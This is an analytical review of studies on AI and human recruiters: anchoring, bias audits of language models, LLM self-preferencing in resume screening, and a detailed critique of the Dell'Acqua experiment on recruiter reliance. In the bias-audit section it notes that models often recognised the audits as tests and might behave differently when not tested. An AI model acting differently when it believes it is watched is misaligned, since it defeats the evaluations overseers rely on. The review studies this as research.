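The first answer seems to have influenced how the recruiters scored the later ones, an effect known as anchoring. Their scores for the first answer correlated above 0.80 with their scores for each later one, compared with 0.49 to 0.56 for the AI. Adding the recruiters' later scores barely improved the prediction, though those scores should have added new information if the recruiters had judged each answer afresh. With the AI's scores, each extra answer did improve the prediction. Anchoring therefore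 seems a more likely explanation for the recruiters' high correlations than good candidates simply answering every question well.

The recruiters also gave many candidates similar ratings. Nearly half of their scores fell between 3 and 4 on the five-point scale, and so many candidates tied near the top that the cut-off score for the best tenth was the same as for the best quarter. A firm could not have used these scores to pick out the best 100 people to interview.

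All these results come from only four evaluators, who earned a fixed wage and had no stake in the hires. A recruiter who has to face the hiring manager afterwards might take more care. The tool also had an advantage because its makers trained it on more than 125,000 interviews, each rated by two or three experts, so it learned to imitate human raters while averaging out their individual moods and habits. This may be the same effect that lets a formula beat the recruiter it imitates.

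### What the recorded interview costs

A firm can score recorded interviews only if applicants agree to record them. Avery and colleagues asked a control group just to click a link to confirm their interest, and 85% did. Of those invited to a recorded ("asynchronous") interview, 40% completed it. In a small group of 94 invited to a live online interview, 68% took part.

Strong applicants dropped out too. Among people with resume scores in the top quarter, 89% of the control group continued, compared with 40% of those who had to record an interview. Women were about five percentage points less likely than men to finish one. The researchers told some applicants that a person would assess them and others that AI would, and the two groups differed by only three percentage points, which could be chance. The recorded format seems to put people off more than AI assessment does. In a follow-up experiment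 with 606 people, those who imagined a recorded interview thought the process was less fair and expected more competitors at the same stage.

The AI therefore ranked the remaining candidates better, but more than half of the people it could have ranked had left the hiring process. A firm that switched from live interviews scored by people to recorded interviews scored by AI could hire worse candidates, even if the AI scores candidates better.

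### Whether a job elsewhere shows who was right

The LinkedIn outcome exists for most applicants, whether or not anyone would have shortlisted them, so the study largely avoids the problem of selective labels. Everyone in the study had applied for a job, so it makes some sense to treat finding one as a success.

But getting a job is different from doing it well, and a tool that overrates fluent talkers, as employers do, would look accurate on this measure. The measure may also be partly circular. More than 60% of Fortune 100 companies used the interview platform at the time, so some applicants may have got their new jobs partly because the same tool, or a similar one, scored them highly again.

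The measure also counts someone who stayed in a good job as a failure, and about 30% of those interviewed were in full-time work when they applied. The AI also did better among unemployed applicants, for whom this problem doesn't arise. Promotions would have come closer to measuring performance, but fewer than 2% of applicants appeared to have had one.

At most, the results show that the AI's scores ranked applicants' general employability better than the four evaluators' scores did. It is much less certain whether the AI's scores identified the best programmer for the team that was hiring, because a candidate can appeal to most employers and still lack the one skill this employer needs.

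### Algorithms trained on a firm's own hiring

Two studies of resume screening use outcomes from the employer that was hiring. *Hiring as Exploration* (Li, Raymond and Bergman, *Review of Economic Studies*, 2026) compares the recruiters at a large American company with two algorithms that learned from the company's past decisions. The first picks the applicants who seem most likely to be hired if interviewed. The second also gives applicants extra credit when that estimate is uncertain. If two applicants look equally promising, it picks the one less like those the company has usually interviewed, because it will learn more from that interview.

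The researchers estimate that the firm would have hired 32% of the people the first algorithm picked for interview and 27% of those the second picked, compared with 10% of the recruiters' choices. Black and Hispanic applicants made up 9.4% of the people the recruiters interviewed, but would have made up 4.2% under the first algorithm and 24.3% under the second. So an algorithm's design can matter as much to these applicants as whether the firm uses one.

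The algorithms never made real selections, and the firm had not interviewed many of the applicants they would have picked. The researchers estimated the missing results from interviewed applicants with similar resumes. This works only if the recruiters weren't using relevant information missing from the data. To check, the researchers compared strict recruiters with lenient ones, as Angelova and colleagues did with bail judges. If recruiters could spot quality that the data didn't show, the applicants strict recruiters let through should have done better than those lenient recruiters let through, but they didn't.

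The comparison still favours the algorithms in one respect, because the researchers built them to predict who would be hired and then judged them on that, while the recruiters may have had other aims. For a small group of hires with performance ratings and promotion records, the algorithms' scores also tracked later success better than a model of the recruiters' choices did, but that group is too small and selected for the result to be conclusive.

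Cowgill's 2020 field experiment is stronger evidence because the algorithm actually sent people to interview. The candidates it selected were 14% more likely to pass their interviews and receive an offer, 18% more likely to accept one, and more productive once hired. Many had unconventional backgrounds, such as a degree from a less prestigious college or no employee referral.

An algorithm trained on recruiters' decisions can find people whom recruiters overlook. Cowgill attributes this to the recruiters' inconsistency. They usually rejected unconventional candidates but occasionally let one through, and the algorithm learned from how well those few did. If the recruiters had rejected every such candidate, the algorithm would have had no successes to learn from and would have copied their bias.

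### What language models get wrong

Many recruiters now use general-purpose language models, which have no record of how a firm's past hires turned out. Researchers usually test these models by changing a detail that shouldn't matter, such as the applicant's name, and checking whether the answer changes. These audits can reveal unfairness and instability, but they can't measure how often a model picks the better candidate, because when resumes are otherwise identical, neither candidate is better.

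Newer language models respond differently to applicants' names than older ones did. In *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026) gave fourteen models 24,024 pairs of applicants who differed only in having a typically Black or typically White name. GPT-3.5, the only model from 2023, advanced applicants with White names 2.12 percentage points more often. None of the later models significantly favoured White names, and nine favoured Black names, by up to 3.01 points. GPT-3.5 also favoured men by 1.92 points, while most of the later models favoured women, one of them by 5.80 points.

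In a field experiment with some 83,000 fictitious applications, distinctively Black names reduced the chance of a reply from employers by 2.1 percentage points. GPT-3.5 was about as biased as those employers. Several newer models have a bias of similar or smaller size in the other direction, which is also unfair to qualified White men who lose interviews because of it.

Even those gaps may be disappearing. Vohra and Ravikiran (2026), in *The Audit Decides the Verdict*, put 40,726 requests about hiring, lending and medical triage to five more recent models. After correcting for the number of comparisons, they found no significant difference between names in any of 36 planned tests. For shortlisting, the gap between Black and White names was 0.2 points, not clearly different from zero. But the hiring part used only twelve base resumes, and the models often identified the more obvious tests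 as tests. They might respond differently when they don't detect a test.

Yes/no decisions can also hide a difference that appears in other outputs, such as salary estimates. Keita, Alhamadani and colleagues (2026), in *Before a Human Reads the Name*, made twelve versions of each of 2,484 resumes, with the same work history but different signs of gender and ethnicity. They asked five older models to estimate a salary for each version. Every model's estimates were 1% to 3% higher on average for the male versions. Part of the gap came from wording, since the researchers described the men with words like "decisive" and the women with words like "empathetic". Where the name, title and pronouns had a detectable effect of their own, they accounted for between a third and three fifths of the gap.

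Removing names from resumes doesn't necessarily prevent bias. In *Small Changes, Big Impact* (2026), subtle cultural markers in anonymised resumes still changed the outcomes, and 18 models tended to rank the eight demographic groups in a similar order. If a firm checks one language model's shortlist with another, the second may therefore make the same mistake. Names can also have an effect before anyone scores the resume. *Bias in the Tails* (2026) found that a candidate's name subtly changed the summaries that models wrote, for instance in how much they emphasised leadership and initiative, and that this made hiring decisions based on those summaries less stable. A recruiter who reads only the summary can't tell that the name affected it.

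An employer can't choose a model by its bias audit result alone. *Bias Audits Detect Bias but Disagree on Ranking* (2026) applied ten tests to ten leading models, and the tests mostly disagreed about which models were the most biased. In one hiring test, models favoured the younger candidate, while in another test of the same general type they favoured the older one. Commercial products also add their own instructions and filters, so a good result for the underlying model is weak evidence that the product is unbiased. Gao and colleagues report that in June 2026 a federal judge in California let class-action claims proceed against the software company Workday, whose screening tools allegedly discriminated against Black applicants, women and older workers.

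Screening algorithms can have faults unrelated to demographics. In *AI Self-preferencing in Algorithmic Hiring*, Xu, Li and Jiang (2025) had several language models rewrite 2,245 resumes that people had written before generative AI became common. When the models acted as screeners, most of them strongly favored their own versions over the human originals, even after the researchers controlled for quality. In simulated hiring for 24 occupations, applicants who used the same model as the employer were 23% to 60% more likely to be shortlisted than equally qualified people who wrote their own resumes. The gap was especially large in sales and accounting.

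The models date from around 2024, and newer ones may differ. Two simple remedies, telling the model to ignore where a resume came from and having it vote with smaller models, reduced the preference by between 17% and 63%.

The order in which candidates are listed also affects how models rank them. Vohra and Ravikiran found that models ranked an applicant about a tenth of a place higher when that applicant was listed first of four, an effect at least as large as any the study measured for names. Adding an irrelevant candidate could also change older models' choices. Valkanova and Yordanov (2024), in *Irrelevant Alternatives Bias Large Language Model Hiring Decisions*, asked GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 to choose between two candidates with different strengths, then added a third who was slightly worse than one of them in every respect. The models became more likely to choose the candidate who was better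 than the third in every respect. Firms can reduce the effect of order by running each comparison several times with the candidates shuffled, but this costs more and is easy to forget.

### Where the errors differ

How far a recruiter can improve on the AI depends on whether the two misjudge the same candidates. If the recruiter is right 70% of the time, the AI is right 80% of the time, and their errors are unrelated, they will disagree about 38 of every 100 candidates. The AI will be right about 24 of those and the recruiter about 14. If she overrides the AI every time they disagree, the pair will judge 70 candidates correctly, the same number she would alone. If she could tell which 14 she was right about and override the AI only on those, the pair would judge 94 correctly. But if she also misjudges all 20 of the candidates the AI misjudges, the pair can't judge more than 80 correctly,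 whichever decisions she overrides.

In Avery and colleagues' experiment, the recruiters' scores correlated at only 0.43 with the AI's, so the two often disagreed. But the recruiters' scores added almost nothing to the prediction, which suggests that much of the disagreement was noise. If a recruiter marks a candidate down because it is late in the day, she makes an error that the AI doesn't, but this doesn't help her catch the AI's errors.

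Recruiters' choices can look close to random. In *Documenting Differences Between Humans and AI in High-Stakes Decisions*, a working paper from the Inter-American Development Bank, Abril, Rangel and Zanoni (2025) asked 277 recruiters in Ecuador to fill ten vacancies, choosing between two closely matched candidates for each. GPT-4o-mini chose between the same pairs. The researchers scored both the recruiters and the model on how closely they followed the model's typical choices. A mixture of 89% random choice and 11% AI-like choice best reproduced the recruiters' scores.

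The candidates were about equally qualified, so tossing a coin was a reasonable way to choose, and this result doesn't mean the recruiters were bad at their job. The AI's consistency meant that it kept favouring one of two equals. The scale also measures only agreement with the AI, so a recruiter with firm preferences unrelated to the AI's would look random too.

Still, the contrast fits the other evidence. Recruiters' errors vary with the time of day, the applicant's first answer and who does the screening. An AI's errors tend to recur. If a model undervalues an applicant at one firm, it may do the same at every firm that uses it, whereas different recruiters might disagree about her.

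Recurring errors are also easier to correct. A recruiter who knows that her tool undervalues resumes written without AI can review the ones it ranked just below the cut-off. She and the tool could then choose better together than either would alone, although the firm could often fix the tool instead. But she has to notice the fault first, and people often copy biased recommendations. Confidence is not a good guide to when to intervene either, since managers who overruled a job test tended to make worse hires.

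Recruiters and algorithms make some of the same errors, and neither can correct an error that both make. Valkanova and Yordanov note that, in earlier experiments, people were also swayed by the kind of irrelevant third candidate that swayed GPT-4. An algorithm trained on data from a firm's consistently prejudiced recruiters will have the same prejudices they do.

The recruiter's best chance of outperforming the AI is probably to know something that isn't in the file, such as what the hiring manager really needs or why a candidate left her last job. Resume screening gives her little opportunity to use such knowledge, because she and the AI mostly read the same resume. She may also read it quickly. In a study of software engineering recruitment that *Hiring as Exploration* cites, recruiters spent a median of 31 seconds on each resume.

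## Screening resumes with an AI recommendation: the experiment with 181 recruiters

The best-known test of how recruiters respond to an AI's recommendations comes from *Falling Asleep at the Wheel*, a 2022 Harvard Business School working paper by Fabrizio Dell'Acqua. He gave professional recruiters AI tools of different quality and knew the right answer for every candidate, so his is one of the few hiring experiments that can compare a recruiter and an AI working together with each alone.

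In the paper, recruiters who had the better AI chose far worse than the AI would have alone, mostly because they rejected good recommendations. The paper is better known for concluding that recruiters choose worse with a better AI, but the evidence for that is weak, much weaker than for the first result.

### How a better AI could lead to worse decisions

Dell'Acqua starts with a model of a single candidate, who is either suitable or unsuitable. The AI gives the candidate a score s between 0 and 1. The precision of the score, a, determines how well it separates suitable candidates from unsuitable ones. The density of s is a × s^(a−1) for suitable candidates and a × (1 − s)^(a−1) for unsuitable ones. When a is 1, every score is equally likely for both kinds of candidate, so the AI is useless. As a grows, the scores of suitable candidates bunch up near 1 and those of unsuitable candidates near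 0.

If half of all applicants are suitable, Bayes' rule turns the score into a probability that this one is, called the posterior:

P(suitable | s) = s^(a−1) ÷ [s^(a−1) + (1 − s)^(a−1)]

The recruiter can now follow the AI or read the resume carefully. A right decision is worth 1 to her and a wrong one 0. Careful reading always reveals the truth in the model, but the effort reduces her payoff by C, which is less than a half. Her payoff from reading is therefore 1 − C, while her expected payoff from following the AI is the probability that it is right. She reads carefully only when the posterior lies between C and 1 − C. If C is 0.2, she reads the resume whenever she is less than 80% sure of the right decision after seeing the AI's recommendation.

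When a = 2, the posterior equals the score. The recruiter reads the 60% of resumes that score between 0.2 and 0.8 and gets them all right. She follows the AI on the other 40%, and it is wrong about one in ten of those, so the pair makes four mistakes per 100 candidates. When a = 2.5, the AI is wrong about only 7% of the candidates she leaves to it, but she leaves it 61% of all candidates, so the pair makes 4.3 mistakes per 100. The table shows the results for other levels of precision.

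| Precision a | AI alone is right | Resumes the recruiter reads carefully | The pair is right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 65% | 90% | 98.6% |
| 2 | 75% | 60% | 96.0% |
| 2.5 | 82% | 39% | 95.7% |
| 3 | 88% | 26% | 96.3% |
| 5 | 97% | 6% | 98.8% |

As the AI improves, the pair's accuracy falls for a while and then recovers, because the AI eventually makes hardly any errors for the recruiter to catch. The recruiter gains from every improvement. Her accuracy minus her reading effort rises steadily, from about 81 points in the top row to 98 in the bottom row. Only a firm that cares about accuracy and doesn't bear that effort is worse off while the pair's accuracy is falling.

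In the model, a better AI can make the pair less accurate, but not every improvement does. The experiment compared tools that were right 75% and 85% of the time. With C at 0.2, switching from the 75% tool to the 85% tool changes the pair's accuracy in the model by only 0.1 percentage points. If reading takes less effort (C = 0.1), the pair's accuracy drops from 99.0% to 98.4%, and if it takes more (C = 0.3), accuracy rises from 91.0% to 92.9%.

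A bigger problem is the assumption that a recruiter who makes an effort is always right. It guarantees complementarity, with the pair beating the AI in every row of the table. It also means a completely useless AI leads to perfect decisions, because the recruiter then reads everything. Dell'Acqua says he chose perfect accuracy for simplicity, and that with a fallible recruiter the curve would look like a J instead of a U.

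Suppose instead that careful reading makes the recruiter right 90% of the time and lowers her payoff by 0.1, so that she still reads whenever she is less than 80% sure. The pair's accuracy is then 90.0% with a useless AI, dips by about half a point with a weak one, and climbs after that, to 90.0% with the 75% tool, 91.8% with the 82% tool and 93.7% with the 88% tool. A better AI now does almost no harm. The 90% assumption is still generous, since recruiters in the experiment got 72% right without AI.

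The same assumption leads to a second theorem, that algorithm aversion improves decisions. A recruiter who underrates the AI reads more resumes, and in the model reading never makes her decisions worse. Dell'Acqua points out that the model excludes by design a recruiter who overrates herself and overrides an AI with better judgment. Recruiters in the experiment seem to have done that often.

Qi and Wang (2026) reach a more optimistic conclusion with a different model in *The Scaling Paradox in Human–AI Collaboration*. Their worker also puts less effort into each project as the AI improves, but she uses the saved time to take on more projects. As long as she judges the AI's ability correctly, a better AI always raises her total output. Output can fall if she overrates the AI, because she cuts her effort too far, and it grows more slowly if she underrates the AI. In Dell'Acqua's model, by contrast,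 the recruiter has a fixed pile of resumes and gains nothing for the firm by finishing early, though a real recruiter might spend the spare time phoning candidates.

### What the recruiters did

Dell'Acqua hired 181 recruiters from an online freelancing platform at their usual rates, which averaged about $40 an hour. All had at least a year's experience, and 89% were based in the United States. Each judged 44 applications for a software engineering job and could earn a bonus of up to $20 for accuracy. Dell'Acqua told them to judge applicants only on mathematical ability and to select everyone above a certain threshold, however many that was.

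Dell'Acqua built the applications from the records of real people who had taken part in an OECD survey of adult skills, which includes a numeracy test. He therefore had an objective score for every candidate, including those the recruiters rejected, which avoids the problem of selective labels. But the experiment judged recruiters' choices only by the candidates' maths ability, so a recruiter who sensed that someone would be a good colleague got no credit for it.

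He randomly assigned the recruiters to four groups of 45 or 46. One group had no AI. The others saw recommendations that were right about 75%, about 85% or 100% of the time, and he told them roughly how accurate their tool was. The 75% and 85% tools were real algorithms from an earlier study, in which about 400 software engineers tried to predict numeracy from the same survey. The 85% tool was the best entry, and the 75% tool combined two average ones. The 100% tool was a benchmark that displayed the correct answers.

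Recruiters saw one application at a time. They clicked buttons to reveal its sections, chose whether to interview the person, and rated their confidence from 1 to 5. The first twelve applications were practice. Recruiters judged four without AI and then eight with their assigned tool, and after each one they learned whether they had been right. They then judged 32 more without feedback, and the results come from these decisions. Dell'Acqua excluded 19 people who failed an attention check, which left 162 recruiters and 5,184 decisions.

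### Accuracy, time and agreement

For each of the three AI groups, the figure in the table is the average of the group without AI plus the estimated difference between the two groups. The estimates adjust for recruiters' characteristics, so the figures may differ slightly from the raw averages.

| Group | Right decisions | Confidence-weighted score (1–10) | Seconds per application | Followed the AI |
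|---|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 72.3% | 7.08 | 20.2 | – |
| AI right about 75% of the time | 75.4% | 7.37 | 30.2 | 53.1% |
| AI right about 85% of the time | 74.4% | 7.16 | 18.8 | 73.9% |
| AI right 100% of the time | 84.8% | 7.84 | 18.8 | 84.9% |

Recruiters were somewhat more accurate with AI than without it, but only the 100% tool made a large difference. Those with the 75% tool were right 3.1 percentage points more often than those without AI, a barely statistically significant gain. The gain with the 85% tool was 2.1 points, which could be due to chance.

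The headline finding compares recruiters who had the 75% tool with those who had the 85% tool. Those with the worse tool did one percentage point better on yes/no decisions. The p-value was about 0.5, meaning that a gap at least that big would turn up about half the time even if the two tools were equally helpful. The p-value implies a standard error of roughly 1.5 points, so the true difference could be anywhere from recruiters with the better tool doing about four points worse to their doing two points better.

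The case for the headline therefore depends on the confidence-weighted score, where the gap is 0.21 points (p = 0.05 or 0.06, depending on which background factors the analysis includes). A right decision scores from 6 (not confident at all) to 10 (extremely confident), and a wrong one scores from 5 down to 1 as confidence rises. Someone who is right three times out of four gains on average by being more confident about everything, without changing any decisions. Each step up the confidence scale adds a point to three decisions and takes one off the fourth, a net gain of half a point per decision. The recruiters with the 75% tool could thus have gained the whole 0.21 by feeling a little surer of themselves, which would be natural after spending longer on each resume. Dell'Acqua's tables don't report confidence separately, so we can't check.

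The better tool was right ten percentage points more often, but even allowing for these uncertainties, recruiters using it were right at most about two points more often. That should worry a firm about to pay for a more accurate tool, whether or not the tool did harm.

### What the overrides in the 85% group were worth

The 85% tool would have been correct on 85 of every 100 candidates by itself, while the recruiters who used it were correct on 74. This is a clear failure of complementarity, since the gap is several times its margin of error.

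These recruiters followed 73.9% of the AI's recommendations and overrode the other 26.1%. They ended up 10.6 points below the AI, so by the override rule they overturned 10.6 more right recommendations than wrong ones per 100 candidates. These two counts add up to 26.1 and differ by 10.6, which means the recruiters overturned about 18 right recommendations and corrected about 8 wrong ones. Their override accuracy was therefore about 30%.

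Dell'Acqua doesn't report the 30% figure. It is a reconstruction from his accuracy and following rates, and it treats regression estimates as if they were plain group averages. One check is the 100% group, where the AI is always right. A recruiter there is right exactly when she follows it, so the group's accuracy and following rates should match, and they nearly do (84.8% and 84.9%). The 30% also assumes that the tool was 85% accurate on these resumes. If its accuracy were 82%, the figure would be about 35%, and if it were 88%, about 24%. It would stay below one half in any case, because recruiters with the tool did worse than the tool alone.

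Random overrides would have been right only 15% of the time, and the recruiters' overrides were right twice as often. The recruiters caught about half of the tool's errors, but they also rejected more than a fifth of its correct recommendations. Because the tool was right far more often than wrong, most of their overrides were mistakes. The overrides could still help a firm if rejecting a good candidate was much worse for it than advancing a weak one, or the reverse, and the recruiters mostly prevented the worse mistake. The published results don't report the two kinds of mistake separately, so they don't show whether this happened.

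People outside hiring have made similar mistakes. *AI Recommendations and Non-instrumental Image Concerns* (2025) describes an experiment in which participants knew that the AI was right 85% of the time. The treatment made them follow it 4.5 percentage points less often, and their accuracy fell by 2.7 points. The answers they gave instead of the AI's must therefore have been right only about a quarter of the time.

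For the 75% group, the same arithmetic implies that recruiters caught nearly 24 of the tool's 25 errors per 100 candidates, which is not believable for people who get 28 wrong when they work alone. Recruiters in this group also followed the tool's recommendations only 53% of the time, which looks too low, because a recruiter who never saw the recommendations would agree with a 75% tool about 61% of the time if their errors were unrelated. The reported numbers for this group are inconsistent, perhaps because of the regression adjustments, so they can't give a reliable override accuracy. The pair's total accuracy was 75.4%, about the same as the tool alone, so there is no sign of complementarity here either.

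### Whether the recruiters fell asleep

The paper's title suggests automation complacency among recruiters with a good tool, and the time data at first seem to support this. Recruiters with the 85% tool spent 11 seconds less on each application than those with the 75% tool, a drop of nearly 40% that is far too large to be chance.

Recruiters with no AI spent 20.2 seconds. Those with the 85% tool spent 18.8 seconds, which is not significantly different, and clicked through about as many sections of each application (8.2 against 8.1). So there is little sign that the 85% tool made recruiters lazier than usual. The 75% tool, however, made recruiters take about 50% longer.

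Why it did so is unclear. The recruiters may have stayed alert because they knew the tool was unreliable, as Dell'Acqua argues. Or they may have slowed down because a worse tool's recommendations more often contradict what is plainly on the resume, which takes time to think through. They didn't click significantly more than the others, so they seem to have spent the extra time thinking about the same information.

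The errors also don't fit well with the idea that recruiters stopped paying attention. In the 85% group, recruiters accepted about 7 wrong recommendations per 100 candidates (over-reliance) and rejected about 18 right ones (under-reliance). Accepting every recommendation would have raised their accuracy by more than ten percentage points. In the 100% group, recruiters were told that the tool was right in more than 99% of cases, and in practice it had been right eight times out of eight. They still overrode it on about 15 of every 100 candidates, and every override was a mistake.

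Complacency could still have caused some of the damage, because careless recruiters can reject the AI's advice as well as accept it. A recruiter who spends 19 seconds on a resume and then overrides the AI on a hunch isn't paying much attention, even though she isn't deferring to it. To isolate the effect of inattention, an experiment would have to vary how long recruiters spend on each resume while keeping the tool the same.

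Dell'Acqua also uses the random assignment to the 75% or 85% tool to estimate directly how following the AI affects accuracy. The estimated effect is negative but not significant for yes/no decisions, and borderline significant for the confidence-weighted score. This method works only if the assignment affected accuracy solely by changing how often recruiters followed the AI. That condition fails because the two groups also received recommendations of different quality.

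### Experience

According to Dell'Acqua, the results came mainly from experienced recruiters. He counted people as experienced if they agreed that they had considerable experience in recruiting (72% did) or prior experience with AI advice in recruiting (30% did). The table shows each group's gain in yes/no accuracy, in percentage points, over similar recruiters without AI.

| AI's accuracy | Less recruiting experience | More recruiting experience | Less experience with AI advice | More experience with AI advice |
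|---|---|---|---|---|
| About 75% | +0.4 | +3.1 | +1.9 | +4.6 |
| About 85% | +2.5 | +1.0 | +2.3 | +0.6 |
| 100% | +16.8 | +10.9 | +14.3 | +7.9 |

Experienced recruiters gained more from the weak tool and less from the better ones. Without AI, they were right more often than less experienced recruiters (73.2% against 69.9%), but with the 100% tool they were right less often (84.1% against 86.7%). Experienced recruiters may trust themselves more and override the tool more often, which would help when the tool is poor and hurt when it is good. The other studies of human judgement and algorithms make this explanation plausible.

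This evidence is weak, though, because splitting 162 recruiters into four groups and then by experience leaves only a dozen or so people in some subgroups. If we treat the subgroups as separate samples, none of the gaps between more and less experienced recruiters is as large as twice its standard error. Recruiters also rated their own experience, and those who called themselves highly experienced may just be more confident.

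Over the 32 scored decisions, the advantage of recruiters with the 75% tool over recruiters without AI did not grow. It was 3.3 points in the first half and 3.1 in the second. According to the paper's abstract, these recruiters learned to work with the tool and improved, but in the detailed results for those decisions they only got faster. The extra time they took per resume fell from about 12 seconds to 8, with no loss of accuracy. Any other learning must have happened during the eight practice cases.

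### Collins's objections

In *Human-AI collaboration*, the economist Jason Collins (2024) makes three criticisms, the most important being that the AI alone would have done better than recruiters and AI together. Recruiters with the 75% accurate tool did no better than the tool alone, and those with the 85% accurate tool were right only 74% of the time. He concludes that firms should take recruiters out of simple prediction tasks like this one rather than try to keep them attentive.

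The results support him on this task, but it suited the algorithms unusually well. They had to predict a test score from the kind of survey data that software engineers had used to build them. The recruiters had the same sort of facts, and the job advertisement warned them that there wasn't much information about each candidate. They had no hiring manager to talk to and couldn't use anything they knew about the job except that it required mathematics. Collins (2026) similarly argues in *The AI behind the curtain* that statistical models usually outperform people by so much in experiments of this type that there is little room to study collaboration. The result is therefore strong evidence about sorting candidates by a measurable ability, but weaker evidence about jobs where the recruiter has information that the tool lacks.

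A firm may also have to keep a person in the process for legal reasons or because applicants want one. Dell'Acqua asked which tool works best if the recruiter stays, which is a sensible question for such a firm. But the answer doesn't necessarily mean the firm should buy the worse tool. Recruiters with the 85% tool could have gained more than ten points by overriding it less, while those with the 75% tool had no such gain available.

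Collins's second criticism is about the instructions. Recruiters with the 85% tool read that it had performed "very well", that the company was "very pleased" and that it had made "a few" mistakes. Recruiters with the 75% tool read "well", "pleased" and "some" instead. Any of these phrases could have changed how recruiters behaved, and Collins suspects that the percentages had no effect. If the praise caused the drop in effort, a firm could keep the better tool and describe it more modestly.

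The recruiters also practiced with their tools, but eight cases are too few to tell a 75% tool from an 85% one. In eight randomly chosen cases, the worse tool would do at least as well as the better one about 42% of the time. The recruiters must have relied heavily on the description, so the objection stands. The objection matters less to a firm that wants to know the overall effect of a better tool, because vendors also praise their better products more warmly. To find the cause, an experiment would need to give some recruiters the 85% tool with the modest description and others the 75% tool with the glowing one.

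The third criticism is that the evidence is marginal. A small difference between treatments and a p-value just under 0.05 are common signs of a result that won't replicate. Collins expects the accuracy difference to disappear in a repeat, though he is more hopeful that the results on time and effort will hold. In the paper's defence, Dell'Acqua registered his hypotheses and both accuracy measures before he contacted any recruiters, and the two measures showed differences in the same direction. He also used real algorithms and stated their accuracy honestly, while Collins complains that many experiments on people and AI do neither.

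Pre-registration makes it less likely that he picked a favorable measure after seeing the results, but 81 recruiters in two groups is still a small sample. By the calculation in the section on pilots, reliably detecting a five-point difference would take about 46 recruiters in each group, and the difference here was one point. Collins is probably right about the headline, but his criticism doesn't apply to the shortfall against the AI alone, which he regards as the real finding.

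### The popular version

Most people who know of this experiment probably read about it in Ethan Mollick's 2024 book *Co-Intelligence*. In an online excerpt, *Why great AI produces lazy humans*, he writes that recruiters with high-quality AI chose less well than those with low-quality AI and those with "no AI at all". The comparison with no AI is wrong, because recruiters with the 85% tool were right 74.4% of the time, compared with 72.3% for those without AI, and also had a higher confidence-weighted score. Neither difference is statistically significant, so a fair summary is that the good tool helped a little or not at all.

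Mollick also writes that the good AI made recruiters less skilled at judging candidates themselves. The experiment couldn't have shown this, because Dell'Acqua tested the recruiters without AI only at the start and not again after they had used the tool. Mollick adds that these recruiters failed to improve over time, but he leaves out that the recruiters with the weaker tool didn't pull ahead over the scored decisions either.

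A manager who mistakenly believes that good AI is worse than none might reject a tool that would do no harm, or spend money on keeping recruiters suspicious of it when they were already too suspicious. HBS AI Institute's *Is AI Making Your Team Lazy?* avoids this mistake by comparing the good tool only with the bad one, and notes that Dell'Acqua doesn't recommend buying worse AI. But it calls the results "clear and striking", which is too strong for a one-point difference in decisions, and doesn't mention that the 85% tool would have done better by itself.

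### Does better AI hurt in other experiments?

Nobody seems to have repeated the experiment with recruiters, and researchers still cite the 2022 working paper. The closest later test, *Designing Human-AI Collaboration* (Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky, 2025), asked people online to judge whether factual statements were true and showed them an AI's estimate of the probability. People did put in less work when the estimate was more certain, spending about 40% less time on a statement the AI rated as certainly true than on one it rated at 50%.

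Participants who saw the AI's estimates were still right more often, 72.3% of the time compared with 68.9% for those who didn't, although they put in roughly 10% less effort. Agarwal and colleagues measured how accuracy changed as the AI became more certain, and it rose fast enough that more informative estimates should always improve the average decision. They contrast this with Dell'Acqua's result, concluding that people do slack off, but not enough to cancel the benefit of better information.

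In both experiments, people working with the AI did no better than the AI alone. The AI in the fact-checking study would have been right 73.3% of the time by itself, and letting people see its estimates and decide every case did not improve on that. Agarwal and colleagues attribute most of the avoidable mistakes to people's overconfidence in their own judgement, and much less to distrust of the AI. Their participants were amateurs checking facts, so this may not hold for professional recruiters. If it does, it would explain why Dell'Acqua's recruiters kept overruling a tool they had good reason to believe was almost never wrong.

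## Whether recruiters notice wrong or biased recommendations

Dell'Acqua's recruiters lost accuracy mostly by rejecting good recommendations, but they also accepted about half of the wrong ones from the tool that was 85% accurate. Other researchers have studied this over-reliance more closely, some with tools they deliberately made wrong or racially biased. People often followed these tools, but in several of the experiments they had little chance of noticing the errors or bias, and many of the participants were not recruiters.

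### Why people stop checking

Much of what psychologists know about over-reliance on automation comes from people who monitor machines, such as pilots. Parasuraman and Manzey (2010), in *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, reviewed this research and attributed the problem mainly to limited attention. People become complacent when they are doing several things at once and their manual tasks compete with the automated one for attention. A recruiter with candidates to phone and a hiring manager waiting for a shortlist is in much the same position. Somebody will notice if she skips a phone call, but probably nobody will notice that she didn't check the AI's ranking.

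A tool that is usually right also makes checking seem pointless. If a recruiter needs five minutes to check a resume properly and the tool is wrong about one candidate in five, she finds an error every 25 minutes on average. If it is wrong about one in twenty, finding an error takes her 100 minutes. She can reasonably check the more accurate tool less often. But once she stops checking, she no longer learns how often the tool is wrong and won't find out if it does much worse on a new type of job.

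Parasuraman and Manzey distinguish two errors that automation bias can cause. People make an error of commission when they act on wrong advice, and an error of omission when they miss something because the system didn't point it out. In hiring, omissions are probably harder to discover. A hiring manager will complain if a recruiter advances an unsuitable candidate, but won't know about an excellent accountant whose resume no one opened because the tool ranked it 130th.

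The review found complacency in experts as well as beginners, and practice alone did not eliminate it. An experienced recruiter may know exactly what a foreign certificate is worth, but that knowledge doesn't help if she never opens the file. And when she uses the tool, she mostly sees it get things right.

### When the recommendation is wrong

The most direct evidence on real recruiters comes from *Should I Trust the Artificial Intelligence to Recruit?* (Lacroux and Martin-Lacroux, 2022). In this study, 694 French professionals who screen applications compared two resumes for a job, one more suitable than the other. One group received no advice. The others saw a recommendation from either a human expert or an algorithm. The recommendation favoured the better resume in some groups and the worse one in others.

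Without advice, 36% of recruiters ranked the worse resume first. After wrong advice from a human expert, 40% did, and after wrong advice from an algorithm, 55% did. The recruiters also rated each resume out of ten. Those without advice rated the better resume about half a point higher than the worse one on average, while those given wrong algorithmic advice rated it 0.2 points lower than the worse one. Wrong human advice had no significant effect on the ratings.

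Yet the recruiters said they trusted the human expert more, by about 0.4 points on a nine-point scale. Lacroux and Martin-Lacroux suggest that some may have assumed the algorithm had detected something they had missed. That would be a natural assumption for people unfamiliar with these tools, and 63% of the recruiters had never used one. *Recruiters' Behaviors Faced with Dual (AI and human) Recommendations in Personnel Selection* (Lacroux and Martin-Lacroux, 2023) reports a later experiment in which 746 professionals received advice from both sources. They also followed the algorithm more but said they trusted the human more. A firm therefore can't learn how much its recruiters rely on a tool by asking whether they trust it.

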